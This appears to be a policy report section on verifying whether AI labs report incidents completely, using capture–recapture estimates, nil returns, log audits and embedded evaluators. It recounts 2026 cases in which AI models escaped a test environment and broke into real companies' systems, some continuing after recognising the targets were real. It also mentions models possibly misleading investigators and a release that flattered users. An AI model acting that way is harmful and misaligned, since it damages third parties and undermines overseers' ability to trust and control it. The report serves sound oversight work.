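Government testers are particularly useful because they can publish without the lab's approval. AISI detected unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July 2026 and published its own account of the incident. OpenAI (2026) says it learned from AISI on 3 August that its model was involved. AISI had run the agents, so OpenAI might never have found out on its own.

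Because developers see so little of what downloaded models do, Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

### Four labs and one contractor

The best test of a second source in 2026 involved Irregular, a company that measures the hacking ability of AI models for several labs. In one of its scenarios, a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. *Irregular's Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff overlooked that the fictional company's name matched a real website's address. The test environment was also connected to the internet by mistake, so some models attacked the real website.

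Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during Irregular's tests in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that it got into one by repeatedly guessing passwords and into the other two with login details it found in public repositories. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests.

| Lab | How it learned of the incident | When the public learned | What came just before |
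|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review of old logs, 23–24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | Notices from Irregular and AISI |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular | 5 August | A report in The Information the same day |
| Google | Irregular says it told all affected labs in late July | 18 September | A report in The Wall Street Journal |

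Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. One lab's search of its logs led to discoveries at others, but the public learned of them at different times.

Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. The Information reported that the model had also altered the victim's internal environment, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta had promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Meta apparently had not published one by the end of November. On 7 August, a Senate letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its monitoring and its rules for testing models with fewer safeguards.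 Nobody could ask Google the same questions because its cases were still secret.

Google later argued that it had no need to announce the incidents. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google said the victims suffered no harm and the model stopped once it identified the systems as real. Google made sure the three companies knew, but other labs would have wanted to know that Gemini stopped, since Anthropic's Opus 4.7 kept going in the same kind of situation.

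### What a duty on the contractor would add

If Irregular had been required to report to a shared host, the host would have received a record of Google's case in late July, about seven weeks before the newspaper story. It would have found no matching report from Google and could have asked why.

Voluntary disclosure by the contractor, Irregular, did not achieve this. In August, Irregular published an account without saying how many incidents there had been. It claimed to have waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", which would lead most readers to think every affected lab had come forward, but Google had not. Irregular had earlier declined to say whether any labs were affected besides the three that had spoken, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

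A second record would also help establish the cause. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two companies. Each side has a reason to play down its own part, so a host would learn more from both accounts than from either one alone.

However, a contractor can report only what it notices. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. It also says that its logs are full of attacks because the models are there to attack. It apparently didn't recognise the problem until Anthropic pointed it out. A contractor also depends on the labs for its income. The duty to report would have to override any confidentiality clause in its contract, and some labs might respond by moving risky tests in-house, where no contractor would see them.

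### Matching two records

A host with reports from both Irregular and the labs has to work out which ones describe the same event. The simplest way is for whoever files first to get an incident number from the host and pass it to the other parties. Without a shared number, the host can compare the time, the target and the model, though all three caused problems in the 2026 cases.

- **Time.** The entry for Meta's case in the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page carries the date of disclosure, 5 August, not the date of the break-in. For Google's cases, those dates are about four months apart.
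- **Target.** Models from different labs attacked the same website, so a host that matched records by target alone would merge separate break-ins. The labs also withheld the victims' names from the public, and the host would need them in confidence.
- **Model.** Google didn't say which version of Gemini was involved. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, so two labs could describe parts of the same episode.

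Irregular argued that the public disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied in The Record that a shared root cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. A host can accommodate both views by keeping one record for the faulty test environment and a separate, linked record for each break-in.

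A false match joins reports of two different events. The host then counts one event too few and overestimates how much its sources overlap, which makes the pool look more complete. A missed match makes the pool look less complete, because the host counts one event twice and thinks each source missed an event that the other reported.

### Estimating what neither list contains

Once the host has matched its records, it can use capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked.

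A host could do the same with incidents. In a hypothetical year, the labs report 30 events, an independent list contains 20, and 12 appear in both. The host therefore knows of 38 events (30 + 20 − 12). The labs reported 12 of the 20 events on the independent list, or 60 per cent. If that list is a fair sample of all events, the labs' 30 reports are also about 60 per cent of the total, so the total is about 50.

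This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. With n₁ events on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, it is

N = n₁n₂ / m = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

The estimate tends to be too high when the numbers are small, and it fails altogether if no event appears on both lists. Chapman's version corrects most of this:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (31 × 21) / 13 − 1 ≈ 49

About 11 or 12 events are therefore missing from both lists. For this to be right, several assumptions have to hold:

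- Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an event.
- Every entry describes a real event, and the host matches the entries correctly.
- An event's appearance on one list does not affect its chance of appearing on the other.
- On at least one of the lists, every event has the same chance of appearing.

Matching errors can greatly change the labs' apparent completeness even when their reporting stays the same. If the host missed three of the 12 true matches, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would rise from 50 to 67, and apparent completeness would be 45 per cent. If it added three false matches, the estimate would fall to 40, and apparent completeness would be 75 per cent. When staff are unsure about a match, they should calculate the result with and without it.

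### Famous incidents and small numbers

The assumption that the lists are independent is the hardest to satisfy. Famous incidents tend to enter both lists, which increases the overlap. The formula applies the reporting rate implied by that overlap to events of every kind, so it overestimates the share of events that the labs report.

In the example, suppose 8 of the 12 matched events were famous. Without them, the labs' list has 22 events, the independent list has 12, and 4 are on both. The estimate for the less famous events is 22 × 12 / 4 = 66, and adding back the 8 famous ones gives 74. The labs would then have reported about 41 per cent of all events, not 60. This correction is sensible, but the estimate of 66 depends on only four matches. Chapman's version gives a total of about 67.

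The Irregular cases would have the same problem even without publicity. The contractor told the other labs what had happened, so if every lab then filed a report, all the cases would be on both lists and the formula would give an estimate of zero missing cases. A host should record who discovered each event first, and not count a report prompted by the second source as independent.

Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If employees mainly blow the whistle on incidents that their managers have refused to report, the whistleblowers' list will overlap too little with the labs' list. The estimate also leaves out any kind of event that neither list could have included, such as an agent quietly misleading its developers during training.

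A third list can help check for dependence. Suppose journalists find 15 events, 10 of which the labs had reported. If the independent list contains 6 of those 10 but only 1 of the other 5, events that the labs report seem more likely to appear on the independent list. With so few events, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate is uncertain. The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate is

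(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

For the example, this gives a variance of about 39.6, so the standard error is about 6.3 and a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 37 to 61. The total can't be as low as 37, because the host already knows of 38 events. The labs may have reported anywhere from about half of all events to almost four-fifths. With 3 events on one list and 2 on the other, Chapman's estimate would be 3 if both events on the second list matched events on the first, 5 if one did and 11 if none did. A scheme that covers only the most serious incidents at six labs would often have numbers this small.

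### Workplace injuries and drug reactions

Researchers have used capture–recapture where the numbers are much larger. *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) compares a federal survey of American employers with workers' compensation records in six states. It estimates that each source missed a substantial number of injuries, and that the survey missed more. Official statistics come from the survey, and the compensation records revealed a gap in them that better analysis of the survey alone could not have.

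These two sources aren't fully independent either. An employer that discourages injured workers from claiming compensation may also leave their injuries out of the survey. The basic formula would then underestimate how many injuries are missing from both sources. Reports from AI labs and their contractors could have the same problem if they all wanted to avoid publicity.

A simpler method is to take the events found by a second source and count how many the reporting system also holds. This doesn't estimate the total number of events, so it needs fewer assumptions. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of how often harmful side effects were reported. The median study found that 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in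 some of the studies. For particular combinations of a drug and a serious reaction, the median share unreported was 85 per cent.

A host could not use the 94 per cent figure to correct its own counts. The studies came from 12 countries and looked for reactions in different ways, and doctors often disagree about whether a drug caused a symptom. A second source may also miss some of the same reactions as the reporting system. The review is still a useful warning, because doctors in these countries had established reporting systems and most reactions went unreported. A new scheme for AI labs should not assume it will do better until it has measured how many incidents go unreported.

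### Nil returns

The easiest check is a nil return, a signed statement that a member had no reportable events in a given period. It lets the host distinguish a lab that found nothing from one that failed to file. The monthly confirmations that NHTSA used to require did the same. The host needs no access to the lab's systems, and the statement reveals almost nothing sensitive.

The weakness of a signed monthly statement is that the lab is checking itself. An employee could sign the same form every month without looking at anything, and an honest employee can't declare an incident that nobody has noticed. The statement would be more informative if it also gave the number of test runs, the number that staff or software searched, and the number of alerts that staff closed without reporting. This would take more time, and a lab might want the host to keep the number of runs confidential.

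Nil returns work best when the scheme can check them against a second source. If Google had belonged to a scheme that clearly covered unauthorised access, someone there would have had to decide in August whether to report three break-ins or sign a nil return. If they had signed one, a report from Irregular would have contradicted it.

### Random log audits

An auditor who reads a lab's logs can find incidents that staff missed and incidents that staff saw but dismissed. A purely random sample of logs is a poor way to find the missed incidents when bad runs are as rare as they were in Anthropic's tests.

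The auditor can do much better by sampling from runs that are likely to contain incidents. If 2,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had connected to an outside address, and all six bad runs were among them, a random sample of 500 of the 2,000 would have had an 82 per cent chance of including at least one bad run. Reading those 500 transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours. The auditor should also read a few runs from outside the 2,000, in case the rule for choosing them was wrong.

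To check how staff judge incidents, the auditor can sample alerts that staff closed without filing a report. If 6 out of 60 sampled alerts should have been reported, and the lab closed 900 alerts this way during the year, about 90 incidents are probably missing. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 180.

These audits need access to transcripts, alerts and network records, which are too sensitive to copy freely. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the lab's premises and taking away only their counts. To keep the audit independent, the auditor has to draw the sample rather than the lab. The auditor also needs a way to confirm that the list of runs is complete, such as comparing it with billing records for computing power.

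Matias and Zhang warn that training gives some models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers lack a reliable way to prevent this. For an auditor, network records stored where an agent can't access them are therefore better evidence of what the agent did than its own account.

### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside a lab can see how the lab makes decisions as well as what its logs contain. With access to the engineers' chat channels, the evaluator could notice an unreported incident there that an auditor who visits once a year would probably miss.

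In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun to keep its pledge, while OpenAI had only partly kept its promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without approval, though Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators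 have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biological risk non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than employee-level access. He thinks the agreements may well satisfy the White House accord, which asked for less than Altman had promised, and hopes this first phase will lead to something stronger.

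METR cannot see customer data at Anthropic, so it may miss incidents that happen while customers are using the models. It also can't see legally privileged material, and a company that asks its lawyers to direct an investigation may be able to keep some of the most informative documents from evaluators. Evaluators could at least ask for a list of the investigations they are not allowed to read.

Six people could check whether a lab had reported the incidents in its own tracking system, even if they are too few to audit the whole lab. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Checking reports is a much smaller job than assessing every risk, but the team would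 need to set aside time for it, because the pledges mainly concern risk assessment.

Independence is harder to fix, since the labs choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator may still soften a finding to keep its access. A host or regulator could choose the evaluators instead, or at least rotate them. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose the limits on access. The interviews would be especially useful for finding reports that managers had stopped.

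OpenAI and Anthropic are also negotiating a deal to test each other's commercial models, according to Mint. Such tests may reveal dangerous behaviour, but they would not show which incidents had gone unreported, because neither company would see the other's internal records.

### Independent investigation

Investigators who study one serious case in depth can find facts that the lab's report left out, as well as earlier warnings and similar events that never led to reports. GovAI, which wants laws to require such investigations, notes that the voluntary investigations in 2026 produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

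Investigators need more than the logs of the incident. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in April 2025, that flattered users excessively. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but together caused the problem. An outsider with only transcripts would have struggled to explain the flattery.

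Investigations this deep are expensive and expose more secrets than any of the other checks. A scheme can run only a few a year, so it should decide in advance which events qualify. Otherwise a lab could argue each time that its case wasn't serious enough. Irregular suggests agreeing beforehand on a framework for sharing sensitive evidence such as transcripts, which would save time after an incident.

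An investigation can't measure how complete a whole pool is, because serious cases are unusual and attract unusual attention. If investigators find five unreported warnings behind one break-in, that doesn't mean every reported incident has five behind it. The host should choose the investigators and set their terms. The Record reports that AISI committed to an independent review of its own incident, which is a good precedent because testers make mistakes too.

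### Publishing the completeness figure

A host that has matched its records can publish an estimate of how complete the pool is, so that readers can see the gap that a plain count would not show. In the example above, the host might report that an independent source found 20 events, that members had reported 12 of them, and that members' 30 reports probably represent between half and four-fifths of all events. It should also explain where the second list came from and how many matches were doubtful.

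The host needs both lists and enough detail to match them, but it can publish the result without naming any lab or victim. With only six members, even a total may sometimes reveal a lab's identity, and the host could combine results from two or three years to prevent this. The extra work is small once the matching is done.

A host may want its scheme to look successful, and members may press it to choose a second source that mostly contains cases they have already reported. A statistician who works for neither should therefore be able to check the calculation. The host should publish the estimated share of incidents reported even when it is low. A scheme that finds it has received reports of 40 per cent of its members' incidents is in a better position than one that has never checked, because it can find out next year whether the share has changed.
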